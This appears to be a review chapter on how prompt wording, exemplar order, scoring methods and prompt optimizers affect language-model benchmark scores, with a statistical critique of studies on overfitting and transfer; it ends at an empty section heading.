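Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, kept the same exemplars and changed only their order. Four exemplars can be arranged in 24 orders. On SST-2, where the task is to label film-review snippets as positive or negative, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. The bad orders mostly made the model give one label far too often. Correcting for that bias raised the scores, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

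Using a larger model made order matter less on some tasks. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation on SST-2 fell to 0.6 points, but on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it was still 7.3. Good orders did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next size down. The rank correlation between the orders' scores on two sizes of GPT-3 was only 0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger GPT-3 scored nearly the same with every order on SST-2, so its ranking of them is mostly noise. A newer study, *Order Matters* (2025), compares the effect of reordering exemplars with that of replacing them, and again finds that ordering matters and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

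Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether the content of an instruction matters at all. Their task was textual entailment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates before running any of them and didn't revise them afterwards, so they did not select templates by score. Some described the task properly, such as one asking whether we are "justified in saying" the second sentence. Others were misleading ("is this a sports news?") or irrelevant, including a remark about boiling bonito flakes. They trained most of the models on up to 256 labelled pairs in each template, but gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt.

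Models learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. The misleading templates gave mixed results, and every model did worse with at least one kind. Models did much worse on average with templates that contained no words. Without any labelled examples, most models were barely above chance regardless of the template's wording. The clearest exception was T0++, a model trained on many tasks with hundreds of written prompts. It was the only model to score significantly differently with every category of template.

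This seems to conflict with the trigger-sentence experiment, where irrelevant sentences were useless. The results probably differ because the text served a different purpose in each case. In the entailment experiments, the labelled examples had already taught the model the task, and the answer was a single word. Kojima and colleagues gave no examples, and their sentence had to make the model write out several steps before answering, which a remark about a restaurant doesn't do.

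### Encouraging phrases and optimized prompts on GSM8K

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) tested 60 system messages, which are instructions placed before the conversation, on arithmetic questions from GSM8K. Each message combined one of five openings (such as "You are an expert mathematician."), one of three task descriptions and one of four closing phrases (such as "This will be fun!"). Three open models answered up to 100 questions, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the results for 100 questions with chain-of-thought prompting.

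| Model | No system message | Average of the 60 | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 40.3% | 35–44% | 1.8 points |
| Llama2-13B | 47% | 45.4% | 41–49% | 1.6 |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 66.2% | 62–70% | 1.8 |

Chance could account for nearly all of these swings, which Battle and Gollapudi call dramatic. If the 60 messages were equally good, scores on 100 questions would still vary this much as long as any two messages led to different results on 5% to 7% of the questions. Mistral-7B did worst with no message at all, which may be the one real effect. The wording of the message also matters far less than chain-of-thought prompting. Without it, none of the three models scored above 18% on the same questions with any message.

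They then compared the best encouraging phrases with prompts that each model wrote for itself using DSPy, a software library that includes prompt optimizers. The optimizer used a separate set of 100 questions.

| Model | Encouraging phrase, optimizer's questions | Encouraging phrase, evaluation questions | Optimized prompt, optimizer's questions | Optimized prompt, evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
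| Mistral-7B | 23% | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| Llama2-13B | 25% | 47% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama2-70B | 39% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Battle and Gollapudi conclude that the optimized prompts are better and generalize better, because those prompts have a higher average score across the two sets and a smaller gap between their scores on each. But they appear to have picked the encouraging phrases by their scores on the evaluation questions, so each kind of prompt scores higher than the other on the questions used to choose it.

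Selection can't explain the whole pattern. Picking the best of 60 messages whose scores have a standard deviation under 2 points would inflate the score by about 4 points, but scores for the encouraging phrases differ by 20 to 31 points between the two sets. Perhaps the optimizer's questions were harder, but then the optimized prompts should have scored lower on them too, unless those prompts were badly overfitted. Or the difference may come from the opening words of the answer, which the optimizer wrote along with the system message. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

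Llama2-70B produced the oddest of the optimized prompts, using 50 questions. The prompt addressed the model as the commander of a starship and began the answer as a captain's log. It scored 66% on the questions used to choose it and 52% on the 50 evaluation questions. With no system message, Llama2-70B had scored 60% on those evaluation questions. The eight-point difference is only four questions, but it gives no reason to think that a Star Trek theme improves arithmetic.

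### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored and not from the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules, and also had another language model judge whether each answer matched the key.

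One of the usual scoring rules is rigid matching. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the standard rule counts the words an answer shares with the answer key. If the key is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches, so the answer gets half marks. A template that elicits digits will therefore score higher here than one that elicits words, even though both answers mean the same thing.

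Another is *likelihood scoring*, which is common for multiple-choice questions. The program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the highest, without having the model write an answer. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model about to comply will give nearly all its probability to the word "I". If the program then compares the small probabilities left for the bare letters A to D, its pick may have little to do with the option the model would have named.

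On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The language-model judge also made the ranking of models more consistent across templates. For the same four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

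The choice of scoring made almost no difference on MATH, a set of competition problems. The usual matching rule for MATH already recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. So a language-model judge isn't necessary if the matching rule is good enough.

Older models show the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a language model judged the answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This casts doubt on the size of the effects that Sclar and colleagues reported, because they used a form of likelihood scoring for most models and required GPT-3.5's answer to begin with the exact label. The scoring method also mattered in their own data, where a single formatting change moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 24% of cases when the answer had to begin with the exact label, and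 in 11% when the scorer compared probabilities. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks, so it is unknown how much of the 7.5-point median would remain.

The criticism applies less well to the other early results. A bad exemplar order made GPT-2 label most reviews positive or most of them negative, and a judge would mark those answers wrong too. The trigger sentences changed how much reasoning the model wrote out. Hua and colleagues used milder templates, most of which only rephrased the request or relabelled the options.

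Even with better scoring, results on some individual questions still depend on the prompt's wording. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues treat this as high agreement, but the verdict changed at least once on about a third of the MATH questions and half of the GPQA ones. Average accuracy stays steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

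Wording still distorts likelihood scores in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests four open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording narrows the gap between the English and Spanish scores. Part of the apparent gap in knowledge therefore came from the models assigning higher probability to certain phrasings.

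### Measurements from 2026

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurement of how wording affects scores in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They reworded the benchmark questions but kept the instructions fixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about prompts. The study covers more than twenty models. The newest is GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. A language model reworded the questions, other models checked that the meaning was unchanged, and human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs of original and reworded questions they examined.

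The median model answered 20% to 24% of the questions in GSM8K and in MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the share was 37%. Models with similar average scores can differ in how consistent they are across wordings. On a tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same average score across all wordings. But given five wordings of a request, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to get all five right and 6.8 points less likely to get at least one right.

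Models also vary when they answer the same text twice, so Faghih and colleagues tested whether rewording adds to that variation. Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it was more common for one answer to be right and the other wrong when the two answers were to different wordings than when they were to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. Built-in reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce sensitivity to wording. Turning it on in the Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average, but reduced the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points.

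Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much larger effects. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 93.4% on a sample of 500 GSM8K questions, but 38.2% if a question counts only when the model gets the original and every rewording right. This measure is very strict. With about twenty rewordings per question, the score would fall that far if each one independently made just 4.4% of the correct answers wrong. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. In the paper's printed example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a string of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it lacks the information to answer. Only language models checked the rewordings. With different models for generating, checking and judging, the average share of questions that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to as little as 34%.

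Thakur and colleagues report only 48.0% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the original GSM8K wordings, whereas *Inference for Reasoning Models* found about 90% for the same model with a sensible extraction rule. Something in Thakur and colleagues' set-up, perhaps a limit on output length, probably lowered the model's score even before any rewording, which is another reason for caution.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four open models on the same questions with different prompt templates. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual questions came from the interaction between template and question, meaning that a template helped on some questions and hurt on others. The share exceeded 70% on two of the language-understanding tasks. A single template was rarely the best or the worst on every question.

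This helps explain how average scores can stay steady while so many individual verdicts change. The winner's curse can still occur, because templates with the same true accuracy can score differently on a small sample.

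## Tests on new questions from the same benchmark

Testing a prompt on held-out questions measures sample overfitting directly. In published tests, some tailored prompts keep their whole advantage over the plain prompt, while others score below it. The result depends mostly on how many questions the search used and how much room for improvement the plain prompt left.

### Choosing a prompt with only a few labelled examples

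Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier few-shot results relied on more data than they appeared to. A prompt might contain only five examples, but researchers had often picked its wording by trying several versions on a large set of other labelled questions. Perez and colleagues call it *true* few-shot learning when the researcher chooses the prompt using only the five examples.

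They tested two ways of choosing a prompt using five examples. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the model sees four of the examples, and the researcher records the probability it gives to the right answer for the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each example held out in turn and chooses the prompt with the best average score. In minimum description length, the model sees the examples in sequence, and the researcher scores each answer given only the examples before it. This favours prompts that help the model learn the task from fewer examples. For both methods, they averaged the scores over all 120 orders of the five examples.

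The main test used 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about twelve candidate prompts for each. Across nine models, the largest of them GPT-3, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and there was a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. Raising the number of examples to 40 didn't clearly help.

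The shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably too high. The team identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test questions, about 120 for each kind of fact, so its score is partly luck. If the answers from twelve equally good prompts differed on 10% of the questions, the highest-scoring prompt would look about 3 points better than it was. The comparison with the average prompt doesn't have this problem, and its result is more damaging. But these tests measured recall and classification, not reasoning, and used models from 2020 or earlier.

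### How a prompt optimizer works

Prompt optimizers make the same kind of choice with more candidates and usually more questions. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced one called OPRO, which worked as follows on GSM8K:

1. The program draws 3.5% of the 7,473 training questions, about 260, and keeps this sample for the whole search. It scores a starting instruction on them. "Let's solve the problem" got 60.5%.
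2. A language model reads the twenty best instructions so far, with their scores and three example questions, and proposes a new instruction that should score higher. The program asks for eight proposals per step.
3. The model whose prompt is being tuned answers the sample questions with each proposal, and the program scores the answers.
4. The new instructions and scores join the list, and the program returns to the second step, up to 200 times.
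5. The researchers run the instructions it found on the 1,319 test questions.

Other optimizers differ mainly in how they revise the prompt. GEPA, which several later studies use, also gives the model that proposes new prompts the wrong answers and written feedback on them, so that it can identify the causes of the errors.

With Google's PaLM 2-L, OPRO found its best-known instruction at step 107: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on both the sample and the test questions. The starting instruction scored 60.8% on the test questions, so nearly all of the 20-point gain carried over to them. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, 8 points below the new instruction. The published table lists the instruction with the highest test score from each search, so the test questions influenced the choice, but with 1,319 questions this should add only a point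 or two to the score. In other experiments in the same paper, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the search questions than on the test questions.

The method did worse with weaker models. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the GSM8K search with Meta's Llama 2. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the optimized instruction scored 31.2%, against 32.8% for "Let's think step by step". On the 70-billion-parameter version, the optimized instruction was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to arithmetic. It scored 28.0%, against 39.4% for "Let's think step by step".

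### Six optimizers against a plain prompt

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimizers on Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-range Anthropic model from 2025. Each run tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, then tested the prompt it selected on 100 held-out questions. In 49% of the 72 runs (six optimizers on four tasks, with three repeats), the optimized prompt scored below the plain zero-shot prompt.

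Of the four tasks, Feedback-Bench and HelpSteer2 involve judging the quality of answers, WildBench consists of real users' requests to chatbots, and XSum involves summarizing news articles. None of the four was arithmetic or commonsense reasoning.

| Task | Plain prompt | Average of the six optimizers | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
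| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The 49% figure averages over tasks with different results. All six optimizers beat the plain prompt on HelpSteer2, so most of the 35 losing runs must come from the other three tasks. If all 35 did, the optimized prompt lost in 65% of the runs on those tasks. But most of the differences there are under a point, and all 18 runs on a task are compared with the same plain-prompt score. If that score was slightly high by chance, many runs that were really ties would count as losses. The safest reading is that optimization helped on HelpSteer2 and made almost no difference on the other three tasks.

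On HelpSteer2, assessments score higher when they follow a rubric and are written in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can write these but defaults to ordinary prose, and every optimizer that scored above 74 had found a prompt asking for the structured format. These prompts improve scores on held-out questions, but there is little reason to expect the same gain on a task that accepts prose.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on noise, since 20 questions are too few to rank 100 prompts, and on overfitting by optimizers that repeatedly revise their prompts. Prompts from those optimizers scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. APE, which ranks a batch of candidates without revising them, showed no such gap, which is puzzling because picking the best of 100 should inflate its training score too. The gap also depends on which set of questions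 is harder. Comparing the gain over the plain prompt on each set would remove that effect.

They also propose a *headroom test* for deciding whether to run an optimizer. You write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, then score them and the plain prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best candidate beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points, the task is worth optimizing. Otherwise, you keep the plain prompt. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

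The idea is sensible, but the 2-point threshold won't work on most reasoning benchmarks. When answers are either right or wrong, each of the 20 questions is worth 5 points. The best of sixteen equally good prompts that disagree on 10% of questions would lead by about 9 points through luck, so anyone using the test would nearly always decide to optimize. Zhang and colleagues also evaluate the threshold on the same four tasks they used to choose it. On their second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, the best optimizer gained 2.1 points on HelpSteer2, just over the threshold, while the other five did worse than the plain prompt. A version for right-or-wrong questions would need several hundred of them, or a second set for retesting the best prompt.

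### Results on reasoning questions

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on five open models and seven benchmarks, with at most 250 model answers per search. Depending on the optimizer, 7% to 30% of the rewritten prompts scored more than a point below the starting prompt on held-out questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.7.

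On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, the gains were larger, at 3 to 12 points. Much of this may again come from the answer format. HotpotQA's scorer counts the words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and one optimized prompt included a warning that extra words would "cost points".

Liu and colleagues also checked how well scores during a search predict scores on new questions. They took about a dozen candidate prompts from each of 35 searches with their own optimizer and retested them on 40 new questions. The median rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.20, partly because the retest was small and most of the candidates were already among the best in their search. The chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points and the starting prompt by 2.4, so choosing by score had some value.

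*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss on arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 50 held-out word problems that take three or four operations each. It scored 62.4% with a plain instruction and 34.0% with prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 other problems. An untuned step-by-step prompt scored 70.0%.

Singh attributes the loss to overfitting, but an overfitted prompt should do well on the questions used to tune it. After the first round of one search, GEPA's training accuracy was only 36.7%. The plain instruction scored about 33% on the training problems, barely half its test score, so either those problems were much harder or the search marked answers differently from the final test. Singh also used a reimplementation of GEPA. The result is weak evidence about overfitting, though it is a good reason to compare an optimized prompt with a simple step-by-step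 one.

The optimizer in Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses one set of questions for feedback, a second mainly to choose the best prompt, and a third only for the final test. The paper reports the gains on the second and third sets for each search. Over the 17 searches that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the second set and 5.2 on the third. Twelve of the rewritten prompts beat the original on the second set, but three of those did worse than the original on the third, each by one question. With one of these three, written for the American mathematics competition AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 16 out of 30 to 15.

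### A gain that survived on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter kind of held-out question in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. Reports are scored from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0, and otherwise the score depends on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims. Language models do most of the judging.

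GEPA revised the system's two prompts using 24 training tasks, and the team chose among the resulting versions using 24 validation tasks. The final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and none of those topics appeared in the training or validation tasks. Questions about the same article can share facts, so with an ordinary random split, a prompt could have scored higher because it contained facts copied from the training tasks.

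The average mark on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Two more searches with different random seeds produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112. A version without the memorized facts kept only the general rules GEPA had found, such as putting the answer first and supporting one claim per citation. It gained 0.047 on 100 of the tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts, but that sample is too small to establish that the extra text helped.

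On the validation tasks, however, the gain had been 0.202, more than twice as large. Nearly half of the winning text was a list of training questions with their answers. To test whether memorization explained the difference, Lumer and colleagues ran the prompts on the 24 training tasks, where such a list should help most. The gain there was only 0.090. The starting prompts already led to a correct answer on 92% of those tasks, so the list had little to add, and most of the room for improvement was in the citations.

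The remaining explanation is luck in choosing among a handful of versions on only 24 tasks. Based on the published figures, a comparison of two prompts on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so an excess of 0.12 for the winner is not surprising. The excess also varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches, as we would expect if it came from luck.

### Showing the test questions to the optimizer

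An optimizer that sees the test questions can produce a far larger false gain. Mitra and Mahmud showed this with questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay under US rules of evidence. When the optimizer saw only 30 training questions, accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three questions. When they gave it the test questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%, a gain of 17 questions.

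Each condition had only one short search, but the difference of 14 questions is too large to be due to chance. The result also shows that copying can help, unlike in the deep-research study. The hearsay questions are brief scenarios with a yes-or-no answer, and the model was getting almost a third of them wrong. A prompt that included similar scenarios, or rules tailored to them, could correct many of those errors directly.

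For their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimizer not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed. They then searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the datasets and found only a stock mathematical phrase and a true-or-false answer pattern. A search like this can't detect paraphrases, so keeping the test questions away from the optimizer is the only reliable protection.

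### Why the results differ

The table compares gains over the starting prompt on the questions used to choose the new prompt with gains on held-out questions. The last three rows are from Mitra and Mahmud's searches with GPT-4.1 Mini. IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about the form of its answer.

| Search | Questions used for choosing | Held-out questions | Gain when choosing | Held-out gain |
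|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K | about 260 | 1,319 | 19.7 points | 19.4 points |
| Deep-research agent, first search | 24 | 500 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Hearsay | 25 | 49 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| AIME | 32 | 30 | 6.2 | −3.3 |
| IFBench | 14 | 42 | 14.3 | 23.8 |

The number of questions used to choose a prompt explains much of the pattern. Luck would give the best of sixteen equally good prompts a lead of about 9 points on 20 questions, but only about 2.5 on 260. *BayesPO* (2026) tuned prompts on just six examples. On one simple task, accuracy on the full test set fell from 81% to 49%, apparently because the new prompt contained a rule about length that happened to fit the six examples. On another task, accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but one got ten more right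 than the other on 120 held-out questions.

IFBench doesn't fit this pattern because its starting prompt left a lot of room for improvement. That prompt contained little more than an instruction to answer the user's request, while the new one told the model to list every constraint and check its draft against them. An improvement that large shows up even in a search with 14 questions. When no candidate is much better than the starting prompt, the winner's lead is mostly luck. In *SPLICE* (2026), for example, the prompt chosen for grading the sentiment of film reviews led the starting one by 5.9 points on the validation questions and by 0.1 on the test questions.

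Scores on the final test are noisy too. Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on the 30 AIME problems with GPT-4o-mini and got four right, then three. The apparent loss in the table is also one question. Liu and colleagues found that comparisons between optimized prompts had a typical standard error of 2.1 points on up to 200 held-out questions and 1.0 point on 731 to 1,000. Distinguishing a 2-point gain from luck therefore takes roughly a thousand held-out questions, about four times as many as AQUA-RAT has.

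## Tests on other datasets

A prompt can keep its whole gain on a benchmark's held-out questions and still suit only that benchmark. Checking for this requires running the unchanged prompt on another dataset with the same model. In the published tests, the clearest failures came when researchers used a prompt written for one answer format on a dataset that required another. Evidence for subtler kinds of benchmark overfitting is weaker, and some of it may come from how researchers ran the models.

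### Commonsense exemplars on arithmetic questions

In the most direct test, from 2022, Kojima and colleagues prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the seven CommonsenseQA exemplars from the original chain-of-thought paper, followed by arithmetic questions from AQUA-RAT or MultiArith. AQUA-RAT questions are multiple choice, like those in CommonsenseQA, while MultiArith questions require a number.

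| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA exemplars | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| The dataset's own exemplars | 39.0% | 88.2% |

On AQUA-RAT, the commonsense exemplars achieved 57% of the gain from the dataset's own exemplars, but on MultiArith they achieved only 13%. Kojima and colleagues conclude that models use exemplars mostly to learn the answer format rather than the task.

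One of the printed outputs suggests how this happens. In a MultiArith problem, Paige and her friends recycle 14 and 2 pounds of paper and earn a point for every 4 pounds. The model answered in one sentence that they would earn 3 points (the correct answer is 4). The commonsense exemplars reason by comparing options, and with none to compare, the model skipped the working. If it usually did this, that would explain the low score. Prompting with eight of MultiArith's own exemplars that contained no reasoning scored 33.8%, better than the commonsense exemplars with reasoning.

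But this comparison divides each gain by the gain from the dataset's own exemplars. In percentage points, the commonsense exemplars gained 9.5 on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith, so it would be equally fair to say that they helped about the same amount on both. The 57% is also imprecise, because AQUA-RAT has only 254 questions. A gain measured on it has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true share could easily be a third or four-fifths.

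Comparing AQUA-RAT with MultiArith can't isolate the effect of answer format, because the datasets also differ in difficulty, topic and room for improvement. Lettered options change the reasoning too, since a solver can test each one in turn. A cleaner experiment would add options to the MultiArith questions, remove them from the AQUA-RAT questions, and run the same exemplars on all four versions. It would also test arithmetic exemplars on commonsense questions. The results cover only one model, from 2022, so we can't tell whether newer models depend on exemplars in the same way.

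The experiment shows that exemplars can transfer poorly, but it also isn't quite a test of benchmark overfitting, which requires a gain on the dataset the exemplars came from. In the original chain-of-thought paper, the same seven exemplars lowered GPT-3's score on that dataset, CommonsenseQA.

Later work also finds that the result depends on the datasets. *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the value of exemplars from another domain depends heavily on how similar the two domains are. The evidence conflicts on whether more exemplars help. *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (2024) used a single exemplar from another task, chosen because it was similar in meaning to the question, and found that adding more did not help and often hurt. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior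 Knowledge* (2026) instead finds that a benefit becomes more likely above a threshold number of exemplars, and that further exemplars increase it. It attributes the benefit to exemplars repairing the structure of the model's reasoning. The 2022 test can't separate that explanation from an effect of answer format, because the commonsense exemplars and AQUA-RAT share both lettered options and a way of using them.

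### One instruction on twelve datasets

An instruction that names no task or format should transfer more easily to other datasets. Kojima and colleagues tested one such instruction, "Let's think step by step", on twelve datasets. They had compared it with other trigger sentences only on MultiArith, where it did best, so the results on the other eleven show how well it transfers.

By default, however, the closing phrase that drew out the answer varied with the dataset's format (for example, "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is"). A second set of runs used "Therefore, the answer is" on every dataset, with "The answer is" for the plain prompt. The table gives the gain over the plain prompt in both sets of runs.

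| Dataset | Task | Gain, phrase fitted to the format | Gain, same phrase everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | arithmetic, several steps | +61.0 points | +56.6 points |
| GSM8K | arithmetic, several steps | +30.3 | +28.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | algebra with options | +11.1 | +9.5 |
| SVAMP | arithmetic | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| SingleEq | arithmetic, mostly one step | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| AddSub | arithmetic, mostly one step | −2.6 | −2.3 |
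| Last Letters | join the last letters of four names | +57.4 | – |
| Coin Flip | track a coin through four possible flips | +78.6 | +34.0 |
| Shuffled Objects | track three objects through swaps | +21.1 | +23.2 |
| Date Understanding | work out a date | +18.2 | +28.2 |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | +42.1 | −2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge with options | −4.2 | −8.6 |

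Answer extraction, as described earlier, accounts for the 42-point gain on StrategyQA and part of the gain on Coin Flip. On Coin Flip's yes-or-no questions, the plain prompt scored 12.8% with the fitted phrase and 53.8% with the general one, so more than half of the apparent gain comes from answers that the script could not extract. The remaining gain of 34 points is still large.

The sentence made almost no difference on SingleEq and AddSub, which come from the same collection of school word problems as MultiArith. On joining the last letters of names, a task that looks nothing like a word problem, it raised accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6%. If the sentence had been fitted to MultiArith, we would expect it to help most on similar datasets. The datasets with large gains all need several steps, so the differences between datasets are better evidence of where written reasoning helps than of overfitting.

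On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of this drop may again come from answer extraction. When the model could not decide, it often named several options, and the script took the first. For example, when asked what someone needs for getting in shape, the model answered "B, C, and D" and was marked correct because B, exercise, was the right answer. The team read 50 of the answers marked correct and judged the reasoning wrong in 22% of them, mostly for this reason. The script must also have marked some answers wrong because the right option came second, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from answer extraction.

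### A search for irrelevant prompts

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a prompt can raise benchmark scores even when its text has nothing to do with the task, unlike "think step by step", which relates to solving problems. Any such gain would presumably come from a quirk of the model or benchmark, so we would expect it to disappear on other datasets.

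The prompt optimizer was unusual in that its prompts were not supposed to mention the subject of the benchmark or give advice on solving problems. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 24 candidate prompts for each search under these instructions, and a filter rejected any that contained a banned word. For arithmetic, the banned words included "number", "calculate" and "fraction". The candidates could use a persona, a ritual or a style of speech, but they had to tell the model to answer the question directly and to finish with a fixed line such as "Final answer:".

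In each of three rounds, the program scored the candidates on training questions, kept the best five, and had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations on them. Each round used mostly new questions plus some from earlier rounds, so that a prompt could not succeed just by suiting one batch. The team used a separate validation set to choose the final prompt and reported scores on held-out questions.

One prompt found for GSM8K tells the model to act as an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol remains. Another compares answering to a lantern that lights only one step of a path. The team tested four open models on seven benchmarks and compared the results with seven general prompting methods, including step-by-step prompting, and with PromptWizard, a prompt optimizer that does have access to the task.

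| Model | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

On the two smallest models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best general method. On OLMo-3-7B they nearly matched PromptWizard, and on Qwen3.5-27B they beat PromptWizard by 5 points and step-by-step prompting by more than 13. The next table gives the detailed results for Qwen3.5-27B.

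| Benchmark | Content | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for this benchmark | Shared irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 33.0% | 33.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |
| MedQA | medical examinations | 73.5% | 82.3% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 33.3% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 50.8% |
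| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | 58.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 41.9% | 60.2% | 67.1% | 61.9% |

Chance can't explain the 9-point difference on GSM8K, but it matters more on the small test sets. The published percentages imply that only 100 questions were used for MATH500, 90 for GPQA and 50 for MuSR, so a single MuSR question changes the score by 2 points.

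### Whether an output limit explains the low baselines

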